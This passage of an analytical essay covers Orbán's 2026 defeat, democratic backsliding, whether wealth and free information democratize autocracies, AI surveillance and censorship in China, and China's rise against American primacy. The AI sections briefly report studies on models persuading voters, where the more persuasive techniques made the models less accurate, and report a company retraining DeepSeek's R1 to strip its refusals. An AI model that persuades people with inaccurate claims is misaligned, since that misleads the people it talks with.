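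Hungarian voters removed Orbán on April 12, 2026, in favour of Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider until he broke with the party two years earlier. With nearly all votes counted, OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026) put Magyar's party, Tisza, at 53 percent and Fidesz and its ally at 38. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reports a record turnout of 79.5 percent in what was Tisza's first parliamentary election. Orbán conceded the same night. Fidesz, expecting to be the largest party, had written electoral rules that favour the largest party, and these helped Tisza win 138 of the 199 seats, a two-thirds majority.

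V-Dem would say that a country can be an autocracy even if its ruler loses an election and leaves office, because a ruler who becomes unpopular enough can lose even an unfair election. This is plausible, but such a defeat also gives some support to critics who think expert ratings have been too harsh.

The European Union probably helped to defeat Orbán by freezing Hungary's EU funds. The economy was stagnating without the money, and Magyar promised to get it back. Still, removing Orbán took sixteen years and a gifted opponent from his own camp. Undoing the damage could take longer. Poland's voters replaced their government in 2023, yet Nord and colleagues find that the country is still less democratic than in 2015. Magyar has an advantage over Poland's new government because he can change the constitution without other parties' votes, as Orbán could in 2010.

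### Why it happened

Gunitsky's theory that democratic waves partly roll back explains some of these losses. It predicts that democracy will fail mainly where its prospects were already poor. Freedom House's figures for the Partly Free countries fit this well, as do the 20 of V-Dem's 44 cases in which the decline came within five years of a period of democratization. The other 24 declines followed a period of relative stability. They include those in India, which had been a democracy for most of the time since 1950, and the United States. The excitement of 1991 does not easily explain the decline in either country.

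Elected leaders caused much of the democratic decline in these more stable countries. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls their method "executive aggrandizement". They usually start with the media, which 32 of the 44 autocratizing governments now censor more heavily. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party used its majority in 2021 to replace the judges of the highest constitutional court. The new judges allowed him to run for re-election despite a constitutional ban, and in 2025 the legislature abolished term limits.

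This method also makes foreign pressure less effective. After 1991, Western governments learned to punish coups and fraudulent elections, which are easy to recognise and happen on a particular day. A leader who takes over the courts and the press one law at a time gives them no obvious moment to react. But the method doesn't explain why voters chose such leaders, or why so many of them appeared in the same two decades.

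The financial crisis of 2008 may have contributed, and in Hungary it clearly helped Orbán. It cannot have started the trend, which by Freedom House's count began two or three years earlier. V-Dem dates the start of three of the largest declines, in Hungary, Serbia and India, to 2008 or 2009, which makes the crisis look more important than it probably was. India's economy kept growing through the crisis, and the leaders V-Dem mainly blames in India and Serbia came to power several years later.

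The invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits the timing better. It discredited the idea of spreading democracy just as most of the early measures were peaking, and it made it easier for autocrats to portray foreign election monitors and activists as agents of regime change. Russia tightened its rules on foreign-funded groups in 2006, after protesters had overturned rigged elections in Georgia and Ukraine. The United States soon lost some of its enthusiasm for promoting democracy. It pressed Egypt to hold freer elections in 2005, but eased off after Islamists did well there and Hamas won the Palestinian election in January 2006. This made life harder for democrats in many countries, especially in the Middle East. But it is hard to name a democracy that failed because of the war, and Hungary's failed for other reasons.

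Elections that governments held mainly to please foreign donors were vulnerable in another way, because the donors could lose interest or face competition. Niger's military ruler held an election in 1999 to get European aid. In July 2023, soldiers overthrew an elected president. Western governments suspended aid again, and Nigeria cut off much of the country's electricity. This time the junta threw out French and American troops, brought in Russian instructors, and got a $400 million advance on oil sales from a Chinese state company. It dissolved all political parties in 2025.

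Russia and China did not cause that coup. The soldiers blamed the government for failing to defeat jihadist insurgents, and many people in Niger resented France. But the junta could turn elsewhere for support, which the officers of 1999 could not. Russia also helped Lukashenko after he claimed victory in Belarus's fraudulent election of 2020. His police arrested more than 32,000 people during the protests, while Putin offered him a loan and, if he needed them, Russian forces. In both countries, outside support mostly helped those already in power stay there. Such support is a much better explanation for why autocracies have become harder to remove than for why the wave ended in the mid-2000s, when China was only beginning to lend on a large scale.

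Western governments have also given up some of the influence they still had. Freedom House reports that European countries have sharply cut their spending to support democracy abroad, and that in 2025 the United States cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes and refrained from condemning fraudulent elections. The United States still had the world's largest economy and strongest armed forces that year, so no rival had forced these changes.

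## Do wealth and free information turn autocracies into democracies?

With less pressure from abroad, change in autocracies would have to come from within. Amodei expects AI to encourage this by making people richer, healthier and better informed. Many Western leaders in the 1990s hoped trade and the internet would do the same. Wealth seems to help democracies survive, but it creates them slowly and unreliably. Uncensored information can change people's minds, but few people go looking for it.

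### Why rich countries tend to be democratic

In 1959 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset pointed out that rich countries were much more likely to be democracies than poor ones. According to modernization theory, this is because factories, cities and schools produce people who are hard to rule by command and eventually demand a say. But the pattern could exist even if wealth never brought down a dictatorship. Dictatorships might fall for unrelated reasons, such as a lost war or the ruler's death, and the democracies that replaced them might survive only in rich countries.

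To find out which it was, Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, counted how often each kind of government fell in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil.

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Dictatorships that became democracies, per year | Democracies that became dictatorships, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
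| 1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Over 7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

Democracies lasted longer in richer countries. The poorest democracies had an expected lifespan of eight years, while no democracy fell at an income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. One possible reason is that a fight over power in a rich country would destroy a lot, and the winner would have less to gain because they already lived fairly well.

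Przeworski and Limongi were much less convinced that wealth brings down dictatorships. Singapore, East Germany and the Soviet Union all stayed authoritarian for many years after reaching incomes at which one would expect democracy. Taiwan did democratize, but they argued that crediting wealth could be like concluding that a 78-year-old killed by a falling brick had died of old age. A dictatorship with a 2 percent chance of falling each year, for reasons unrelated to wealth, would have had only about an even chance of lasting from 1961 to 1995.

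They may have been too quick to dismiss the idea that development makes a transition to democracy more likely. In their own figures, dictatorships with incomes between $5,001 and $6,000 fell about ten times as often as the poorest ones. The rate drops again above $7,000, but that figure comes from a single transition. In response, *Endogenous democratization* (Boix and Stokes, 2003) argues that development does have this effect, and later work with nineteenth-century data supports that conclusion.

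The finding about survival also looks a little weaker now. Soldiers overthrew Thailand's elected government in 2014, when the country was probably richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Hungary was much richer still when it became an autocracy, if V-Dem's classification is right.

### Comparing countries with themselves

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) raised a more basic objection in *Income and Democracy*. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but something in the two countries' histories could explain both differences. A better test is whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it becomes richer. They compared each country with itself over time and found no relationship between changes in income and changes in democracy from 1970 to 1995, or in a smaller group of countries over the whole twentieth century. They also found that income changes resulting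 from past saving or the growth of trading partners had no effect on democracy.

Income and democracy did rise together over the past 500 years. Acemoglu and colleagues think countries set off on different paths at certain moments, such as when Europeans colonized them, and some paths led to both wealth and democracy. In a follow-up paper, they found no evidence that income affected the survival of democracies either.

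Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing countries only with themselves discards much of the variation in income and can make errors in the data matter more. Gundlach and Paldam (2008) argued that the approach was bound to find no effect. *Panel data models with randomly generated groups* (2025) reanalyzed the same data with another method and found an effect that it calls very small. But its estimate implies that nearly tripling a country's income would raise its democracy score by 0.2 or 0.3 in the long run, on a scale from 0 to 1, which seems a worthwhile gain.

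*Economic Development and Democracy* (Treisman, 2019) found that a country's income barely predicts whether it will democratize in the next year, but is a much better predictor over twenty years. Over that period, an autocracy with an income of $10,000 per person was 69 percentage points more likely than one with $1,000 to start holding at least minimally competitive elections, but only 23 points more likely to become a liberal democracy.

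Treisman thinks wealth makes a country ready for democracy, but something else has to set off the change, usually the ruler's departure. Until then, growth helps the ruler by keeping people content and paying for the police. Incomes in Indonesia tripled under Suharto, whose government looked as secure as ever in 1996. He lost power two years later, after the Asian financial crisis.

Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026), in *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, used a model that lets the effect of income vary with a country's level of development. They found that income helps to predict democracy, but that the direction of the relationship changes with the level of development, which would explain why simpler models find nothing. Civil society, the rule of law and well-established parties were much better predictors, and a determined autocrat tries to prevent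 all three however rich the country gets.

If Treisman is right, a burst of AI-driven growth would at first strengthen the dictators already in power. The medical progress Amodei hopes for might even keep them in office longer, since he thinks AI could double the human lifespan and rulers would presumably be among the first to benefit.

AI could also make a country rich without giving its people more power. Treisman argues that the Gulf monarchies grew rich without modernizing because their rulers control the oil and their citizens depend on the state for jobs and cheap petrol. An autocracy that got its income from data centers might look similar. Amodei expects AI eventually to become so good and cheap that most people may have little to contribute to the economy. Strikes would then be no threat to a ruler, and if he didn't need his citizens' taxes, he would have less reason to bargain with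 them. Amodei treats this as an economic problem, but it also weakens his case that prosperity leads to democracy.

### China joins the World Trade Organization

China is the biggest test of these hopes so far. In 1996 the Stanford economist Henry Rowen predicted that it would become a democracy around 2015, because by then its people would be about as rich as those of other countries that had made the change. In March 2000 President Clinton asked Congress to approve permanent normal trade with China, which was about to join the World Trade Organization. He argued that China would be importing economic freedom along with American goods, and that people with the power to realize their dreams would demand a greater say. He also compared the Chinese government's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to the wall.

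Clinton did say that membership would not create a free society overnight, and some scholars argue that American officials cared more about trade and stability than about democracy. But the political promise helped win support for the deal, and Clinton's Republican successor, George W. Bush, repeated it.

China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and Rowen's economic forecast came true. Average income rose from about $1,000 that year to over $13,000 in 2024. His political forecast failed. In 2015, when he had predicted China would be a democracy, police detained or questioned about 300 human rights lawyers and activists. In 2018 the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms by 2,958 votes to 2.

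The Communist Party had seen the danger that a new class of property owners might want political rights. In July 2001 its leader, Jiang Zemin, opened membership to private business owners, many of whom already depended on officials for loans, land and permits. These owners had more to gain from good connections than from an election that might bring poorer people to power.

WTO membership may have made China somewhat freer than it would otherwise have been, but nobody can observe a China that stayed out. It may also be too early to expect democracy there. Treisman points out that in 2016 China was still at a level of income where autocracy is common. The only countries that have become much richer than that are democracies, oil-rich dictatorships and Singapore. Xi Jinping is 73, and his departure could set off a change. If China did become a democracy, it is now rich enough that the new system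 would have a good chance of surviving. But believers in modernization have been waiting for a quarter of a century, and Amodei's coalition may have a lead of only a year or two.

### What Beijing students did with a free internet

The Chinese government turned out to be rather good at controlling the internet. Its Great Firewall, which started working in 2003, blocks Google, YouTube, Facebook and many foreign newspapers. People can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN). VPNs were fairly cheap in the 2010s, but only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

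Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left up a lot of harsh criticism but deleted posts that might bring people together in the streets. A ruler can stay in power for a long time with unhappy citizens if they can't organize. The same researchers later estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year, mostly to cheer people up or change the subject.

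Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what would happen if China's internet firewall disappeared. They recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, most of them at an elite one, and set aside the 331 who already used tools to bypass censorship. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest a fast VPN, worth $25 a month, free for 18 months. Some of these students also received newsletters about foreign news sites and could then earn $2.50 for each quiz they answered correctly using the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. The VPN recorded which foreign sites students visited.

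Without the newsletters and quizzes, only 55 percent of students activated the VPN. When Chen and Yang gave other students a free subscription to a Chinese video service, 86 percent activated it within a week. Those who used the VPN regularly spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook, and almost none of it on news. Fear doesn't seem to be the main reason they read so little news, since most of them used the VPN to look at pornography at least once even though they knew the service kept a log.

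The newsletters alone changed little, but the quizzes got students to read the *New York Times*. The students had underestimated how much they would learn from it. They kept reading long after the payments stopped, and 23 percent of them later paid to keep the VPN.

The reading had a large effect. By the end, these students rated their trust in the central government 1.6 points lower on a ten-point scale than students who had not read foreign news. They were more likely to want fundamental changes to China's political system, and they expected economic growth of 5.9 percent, while the other students expected 6.8 percent. The effects were largest among students who had known least or thought best of the government, and among those from poorer families or families without Party members. The students who read foreign news were no more likely to protest, but they were more likely to plan to leave,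 and the share who intended to apply to foreign graduate schools rose from 21 percent to about 35 percent.

News also spread slowly. A student who learned of a censored event told a given roommate only about 12 percent of the time. In a simulation Chen and Yang based on these figures, giving every student a VPN raised the share who knew about the Panama Papers, a leak about the secret wealth of politicians and their relatives, by only 3 percentage points. When every student also got the quizzes, nearly all of them knew about the leak.

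These were unusually privileged young people, and their attitudes and plans are self-reported, although a test designed to detect dishonest answers found almost none. The bigger uncertainty is how the government would respond if millions of people did the same. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Yang concludes that "we need to tell people where to look."

Earlier evidence points the same way. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found that East Germans who could watch West German television were, if anything, more satisfied with their government, apparently because they watched it mainly for entertainment.

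Free information can also hurt elected governments. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that the spread of mobile internet in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 reduced people's confidence in their government, but only where the internet was uncensored. It also helped populist parties in Europe. Autocrats who censor the internet can therefore avoid a loss of confidence that democracies have to accept.

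### What autocrats already do with AI

The best evidence on AI and protest concerns facial recognition, an older kind of AI. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. Good weather normally brings out more protesters, but this effect was smaller in places that had already bought a lot of the technology, which suggests that the cameras suppressed protest. Even so, in November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against COVID lockdowns, and the government dropped most restrictions within weeks. Police then tracked down participants, partly through their phones.

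Anthropic says people alone could not have carried out the repression in Xinjiang, where the authorities combined facial recognition with biometric data and monitoring of communications. It expects better AI to make such systems cheaper and more pervasive. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, but there are signs that officials want such systems. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a language model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police. That October, OpenAI said it had banned users with apparent links to the Chinese government who had asked ChatGPT to help design surveillance tools, including one to track Uyghurs' travel. This evidence does not show how well the new systems work.

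Censorship also reaches AI models. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked various models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Chinese models refused far more of them than American ones did, and their answers were shorter and more often wrong. Users can more easily tell that information is missing when a model refuses to answer than when it gives a smooth but incomplete answer.

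Chinese propaganda can also influence American models. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues showed in *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025) that the text companies use for training contains large amounts of Chinese state media. Commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. Censorship in China can therefore shape a model's answers even if nobody has censored the model itself.

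### Can a conversation change someone's politics?

AI is persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The conversations changed opinions substantially more than reading a written message, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

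Views of candidates seem harder to move, at least in the United States. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points. These are large effects for a single conversation, and the models used are well behind today's best.

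But the participants were paid to have these conversations, as Chen and Yang's students were paid to read the news. They also lived in democracies, where changing one's mind carries no risk. An autocrat can use the same method, and a few minutes a day with an official chatbot may well restore a Chinese student's confidence in the government if a short conversation with another chatbot has made her doubt it.

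### Would uncensored AI escape the limits of the internet?

Blocking is the easiest limit to imagine AI overcoming. People need a connection to read a newspaper's website, but they can copy an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download it, and run a small version offline on a laptop. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer the questions it had been avoiding, and released the result. A firewall can't remove copies people already have, though those copies lack the latest news.

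People normally reach the strongest models through a company's servers, so access can be blocked. China's government currently blocks the chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the companies do not offer them there either. Amodei hopes that democracies with superior AI could provide channels that autocracies cannot block, which may be technically possible. But a frightened government can also shut down all internet access. In January 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran's government cut off almost all internet access, jammed many Starlink satellite connections, and killed thousands of people.

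Demand for political information is a harder problem. AI has an advantage over a newspaper because people use it for homework, work and personal advice, and may come across politics on the way. It can also explain to people why news they would never have searched for matters. But the students in Chen and Yang's study used Google every day for other things without learning much about politics. Most people in China will probably use a Chinese chatbot that is good at everything except politics, just as they use Chinese search engines now. A foreign AI might overcome the lack of demand by repeatedly raising politics uninvited, but that would be close to propaganda, and people might stop trusting the AI.

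People who have learned the truth about their government still need to know that others have learned it too. The AI version of Popović that Amodei imagines could give them excellent advice on tactics, but someone who talks to it in private won't learn whether her neighbours also know the truth. To find out, she has to talk to them, in places where the government may be using its own AI to listen.

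Uncensored AI would therefore probably do the most good in electoral autocracies, such as Hungary under Orbán, where people who change their minds can still vote against the government by secret ballot. China has no such elections, and the students in Chen and Yang's study mostly made plans to leave the country once they knew more.

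## Why did challengers rise against a power that seemed unbeatable?

Economic growth made China strong enough to challenge the United States without making it a democracy. American officials were thinking about how to prevent such a challenge within months of the Soviet collapse in 1991. In March 1992 the *New York Times* obtained a draft Pentagon plan to keep potential competitors from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role. The Pentagon removed this language from later drafts after an outcry. Scholars disagreed about whether the United States could make its 1991 advantage last, and enough time has passed to see who was right.

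### The forecasts

In *The Unipolar Illusion*, Christopher Layne (1993) thought the leaked draft accurately described what officials wanted, but that they would fail to achieve it. He expected new great powers to end unipolarity between 2000 and 2010. He studied two earlier periods when one state was much stronger than the others, France in the late seventeenth century and Britain in the mid-nineteenth. Both times, other countries caught up within about fifty years, partly because they grew faster and partly because the leader's strength gave them a reason to arm. Layne thought Japan and Germany were the most likely to catch up next.

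Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of the balance of power, made a similar forecast in 1993. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he called unipolarity the "least durable" arrangement, partly because dominant countries exhaust themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. He also argued that weaker countries start to balance against a dominant one, even if it behaves well now, because they worry about how it might behave in future.

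Waltz thought this was already happening in Asia. He expected China to become a great power "even without trying very hard" if it stayed united and competently governed. He expected Japan to become one too, and eventually to acquire nuclear weapons. He expected little of the European Union, which had the people and the money but could act abroad only with its members' consent.

*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued that the American lead was too large for balancing to make sense. A country that tried to balance against the United States would make an enemy of it long before matching its power, so it would do better to cooperate. Geography also favoured the United States, which has an ocean on either side, while China, Japan, Russia and India are close together. If one of them armed, its neighbours would be the first to worry and might turn to Washington. Wohlforth thought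 the main danger to unipolarity was that Americans would stop wanting to be involved abroad.

### The numbers since 1991

The table gives each country's share of world output at market exchange rates, and of world military spending.

| | 1991 | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: United States | 26% | 27% | 26% |
| Output: China | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| Output: Japan | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| Output: Russia | 2% | 2% | 2% |
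| Military spending: United States | no world total | 48% | 33% |
| Military spending: China | no world total | 4–5% | 12% |
| Military spending: Russia | no world total | about 2% | 7% |

The output shares come from World Bank and IMF data, some of it obtained through chinadata.live's *China GDP in US Dollars (1960–2024)* and FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for Russian Federation*. The military shares come from SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. It has no world total for 1991 because it lacks Soviet figures. SIPRI warns against combining numbers from different editions of its yearbook, so the change between 2005 and 2025 is approximate.

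Perhaps most surprisingly, the United States has about the same share of world output as in 1991 (first row). China gained mostly at the expense of America's allies, above all Japan and Western Europe, which is awkward for a strategy that relies on a coalition of democracies.

The military lead has narrowed much more. In the early 1990s the United States spent perhaps 25 times as much as China on its military. According to SIPRI (2026), it spent 2.8 times as much in 2025, down from 3.2 times in 2024. Some of the latest fall comes from how SIPRI counts military aid, which it treats as spending by the donor, because the Pentagon got no new money for Ukraine in 2025. But comparing budgets at market exchange rates makes China's forces look smaller than they are, because soldiers and ships cost less there.

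The coalition is in a stronger position than the United States alone. NATO's 32 members accounted for 55 percent of the world's military spending in 2025, and adding Japan, South Korea and Australia brings the total to about 60 percent.

None of the forecasters did especially well. Layne got both the dates and the challengers wrong. In 2010 the United States still had no equal, and neither Germany nor Japan had tried to become one. In a 2006 article, Layne conceded that his prediction and Waltz's had so far failed. Waltz was right about China and the European Union, but Japan still has no nuclear weapons and spends only 1.4 percent of its output on defence, its highest share since 1958. Waltz also said that theory can predict that a balance will return but not when, so it is hard to see what could have proved him wrong.

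Wohlforth's predictions were the most accurate for about fifteen years. Largely as he expected, China's neighbours Japan, India and Australia have moved closer to the United States as China has grown. But he also forecast that no country would rival the United States in any underlying element of power for "many decades", and China overtook it in manufacturing around 2010.

### How long does it take to catch up?

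The forecasters could have done some simple arithmetic. Suppose the leader's economy is k times as large as the challenger's, and that the two grow at yearly rates g1 and g2. After t years the leader's economy has grown by a factor of (1 + g1)^t and the challenger's by (1 + g2)^t. Setting the two economies equal and taking logarithms gives the time to parity:

t = ln(k) / (ln(1 + g2) − ln(1 + g1))

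In 1991 the American economy was worth $6.16 trillion and China's $385 billion, according to *GDP (Gross Domestic Product) of 1991*, so the ratio between them, k, was 16. If America grew by 2.5 percent a year and China by 9.5 percent, China would catch up in about 42 years, in 2033.

| Year | America's economy as a multiple of China's, by the formula | Actual multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 16 | 16 |
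| 2005 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| 2012 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 2021 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 2025 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The formula's good fit in the last row is partly luck. China got far ahead of the formula's schedule between 2005 and 2012, when its currency and prices both rose, so each year's growth counted for more in dollars. Since 2021 the opposite has happened, as China had a property crash and falling prices while America had inflation and a strong dollar. Statistics Times (2026) reports that China's share of world output peaked at 18.5 percent in 2021.

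Adjusting for prices avoids most of this. On that basis, the American economy was only about five times as large as China's in 1991, and at the same growth rates China would have caught up after 24 years, in 2015. Statistics Times (2025) reports that China took the lead in 2014 by the IMF's figures. China's economy is now a third larger than America's on this measure, according to DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead*. This measure is better for a country that pays its own soldiers and builds its own ships, though market rates are better for things it has to buy abroad, such as the machines that make advanced chips.

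China's GDP may never match America's at market exchange rates. If China's economy grows by 4.5 percent a year and America's by 2 percent, China will catch up in 19 years. If China's grows by only 3 percent, catching up will take 47 years, and if both grow equally fast, the relative gap will stay the same.

The formula also shows why even a huge lead can be temporary. The time needed to catch up depends on the logarithm of k, so the size of the lead matters much less than the difference in growth. If the American economy had been 32 times as large as China's in 1991 instead of 16 times, China would have needed only about ten more years to catch up. An economic lead is permanent only if the challenger never grows faster than the leader for long. Poor countries can often grow faster because they can copy what rich ones had to invent. For an AI lead to last, self-improvement would probably have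 to outweigh this advantage.

### Growing inside the American order

China did most of its catching up inside a trading system that the United States had built and policed. Its exports rose from about $72 billion in 1991 to $762 billion in 2005, and the United States was their largest buyer. Foreign companies, which brought machinery, managers and know-how, produced more than half of those exports in 2005. The US Navy protected the sea lanes that carried China's oil.

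The United States helped its most likely challenger because American companies and consumers gained a great deal from trade with China, and many politicians hoped that trade would change the country. Having no rival also made this easier, since a country that fears nobody has little reason to mind when others gain more than it does. Washington had been much stricter with the Soviet Union.

China may have been practicing what Layne's 2006 article calls "economic prebalancing". A country that wants to offset a stronger one first closes the economic and technological gap, because an early arms buildup would alarm the stronger country. Deng Xiaoping's advice that China should hide its capabilities and bide its time sounds a lot like this. But nearly every poor country wants to become rich, whether or not it resents the United States, and China would probably have followed much the same economic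 policies without American primacy.

China's motive makes little difference to the result. This is a problem for anyone who wants unipolarity to last, because a leading power can discourage other countries from arming by treating them well, but it can't discourage them from growing, and trying to do so would mean treating them badly.

Amodei's answer is to share AI's benefits with supporters and withhold chips from adversaries. This might work for a few key products but will be hard to extend much further. Bilahari Kausikan, a former head of Singapore's foreign ministry, argues in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a debate in *Foreign Affairs*, that even America's closest allies will not stop dealing with an economy as large as China's. American tariffs have not isolated China either, and its trade surplus passed $1 trillion for the first time in 2025.

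### Missiles instead of aircraft carriers

Iraq's quick defeat in the Gulf War shocked China's generals. American aircraft and precision bombs had destroyed much of an experienced army that, like China's, used many Soviet and Chinese weapons.

In *Active Defense* (2019), the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel uses military documents to trace China's response to the Gulf War. In January 1993 China's leaders adopted a new strategy that told the armed forces to prepare for "local wars under high-technology conditions". Fravel thinks the main cause was that the war had shown a new way of fighting, which any serious army would have had to study. The change took two years because the Party's leadership was still divided after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and Fravel finds that China makes big changes in strategy only when its leaders are united.

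Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in President Biden's White House, puts more weight on fear of the United States. His book *The Long Game* (2021) argues that Tiananmen, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse convinced the Party that America was now its main threat. The Party decided to "blunt" American power with relatively cheap weapons, such as mines, submarines and missiles, and to postpone expensive ones like aircraft carriers, although the navy's leaders wanted them. Doshi relies on Party texts, which can often be read in more than one way. But the choice of weapons supports his argument, because a country that wanted a general-purpose modern navy would probably not have started with the weapons most useful for sinking enemy ships.

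Two crises made the threat more concrete. In 1995 the United States let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university, Cornell. China, which regards Taiwan as its own territory, fired missiles into the sea near the island that summer and again in March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election. President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China had no good way to threaten them, and Lee won easily. Later that year, China ordered two Russian destroyers armed with missiles that the Soviet Union had designed to attack American carriers.

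In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and blamed a targeting error. Few people in China believed that explanation, and the government sped up work on weapons that could offset American strengths.

By about 2010 China had a ballistic missile designed to hit a moving aircraft carrier from roughly 1,500 kilometres away. Nobody has fired one at a carrier in combat, but an American president could no longer send two carriers toward Taiwan with as little risk as in 1996. Each missile costs a tiny fraction of the roughly $13 billion spent on the newest American carrier. China also expanded its nuclear forces. Waltz counted five to seven Chinese missiles that could reach almost any American target, and thought even these would deter an attack. The Pentagon now estimates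 that China has more than 600 warheads.

China later began acquiring the expensive weapons too. Doshi dates the change to the 2008 financial crisis, which persuaded Chinese leaders that America was weakening. China commissioned its first aircraft carrier in 2012 and its third in 2025. It has increased military spending for 31 years in a row, the longest run SIPRI has recorded for any country.

Brooks and Wohlforth of Dartmouth have long argued that the gap is harder to close than economic figures suggest. *The Once and Future Superpower* (2016) argues that economic growth no longer turns into military power as directly as it once did, because modern weapons are so difficult to develop. China's experience largely supports this. It needed Russian engines for its best fighter aircraft for decades, and it still cannot fight a major war far from home. But to challenge the United States, China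 needed only to make American intervention near its own coast very dangerous, and it did so in less than twenty years.

China learned which weapons to counter by watching each display of American superiority. This is worrying for the entente strategy because Amodei's "stick", military superiority, has to be visible to work as a threat, and rivals would learn from it in the same way. They might then look for the cheapest way to disable it, such as by attacking data centers, power supplies or satellites.

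### Moscow and Beijing

In April 1997 Boris Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin signed a joint declaration supporting a "multipolar world" in which no country would seek hegemony. At the time this was mostly rhetoric. China traded about $6 billion with Russia that year, compared with about $49 billion with the United States, and both governments wanted Western money more than a closer partnership with each other.

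The arms trade was the useful part of the relationship between Russia and China. Russian factories had lost most of their customers at home, and the West had stopped selling weapons to China after Tiananmen, so Russia became the main foreign supplier for China's military programme. A 2001 treaty committed the two countries to consult each other if either faced a threat, but did not require them to defend each other. By 2008 they had settled their last border disputes.

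Russia and China moved much closer after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and Western countries imposed sanctions. Within weeks Russia agreed to sell China gas worth about $400 billion over thirty years. On February 4, 2022, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping declared a friendship with "no limits". Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine twenty days later. By 2024, trade between Russia and China had reached about $245 billion. North Korea went further than China and sent troops to help Russia.

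China did not join the war, and it has never recognised Russia's annexation of Crimea. The partnership is also very unequal, because China accounts for about a third of Russia's foreign trade and Russia for only about 4 percent of China's. Their combined military spending is still only a third of NATO's. The partnership is therefore far from the hard balancing of a formal alliance, and Brooks and Wohlforth can fairly point out that nearly all real alliances are with the United States.

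But Russia and China can help each other without an alliance, as China's supplies to Russia during the war have shown. SIPRI finds that evading sanctions has raised Russia's costs, but Russia has still increased its military spending every year since 2022. Russia and China also create trouble in different places at once. Joshua Shifrinson, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, notes that US officials and experts now routinely say the United States cannot meet all its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time.

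### Did American conduct make it worse?

Waltz thought that without a serious threat to focus on, a country with no equal would have a capricious foreign policy that depended on domestic politics and passing enthusiasms. Such a country might frighten others even if it meant well.

In 1999, for example, NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days to stop its forces from killing and expelling Kosovo's Albanians. NATO acted without the approval of the United Nations Security Council, where Russia and China would have vetoed the bombing. Russia's prime minister, Yevgeny Primakov, was flying to Washington when he learned that it was about to start, and he had his plane turn around over the Atlantic. Many people in the West saw the bombing as a humanitarian rescue, but in Moscow and Beijing it looked like proof that the United States would attack a sovereign country whenever it saw fit. Putin cited Kosovo's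 independence as a precedent when he annexed Crimea.

The dispute over NATO enlargement is harder to settle. Waltz argued in 2000 that taking in former Soviet allies would alienate Russia, weaken its liberals and push it toward China. PONARS Eurasia's *Russia's Strategic Partnerships and Global Security*, from around the same time, also predicted that American decisions on enlargement and missile defence would do much to shape Russian and Chinese policy. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Putin later presented several new nuclear weapons as his response. Many Russians also believe that Western leaders promised in 1990 not to expand the alliance. American and German officials did say things like this during the talks on German unity, but no treaty contains such a promise.

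Defenders of enlargement reply that Poland, the Baltic states and others asked to join because they feared Russia. They add that Russia has since invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which were not members, but has not invaded any NATO country. When Finland joined NATO in 2023 and more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, Putin reacted fairly calmly and even moved troops away to fight in Ukraine. He had also argued in a 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, which suggests he wanted Ukraine for reasons that had little to do with NATO.

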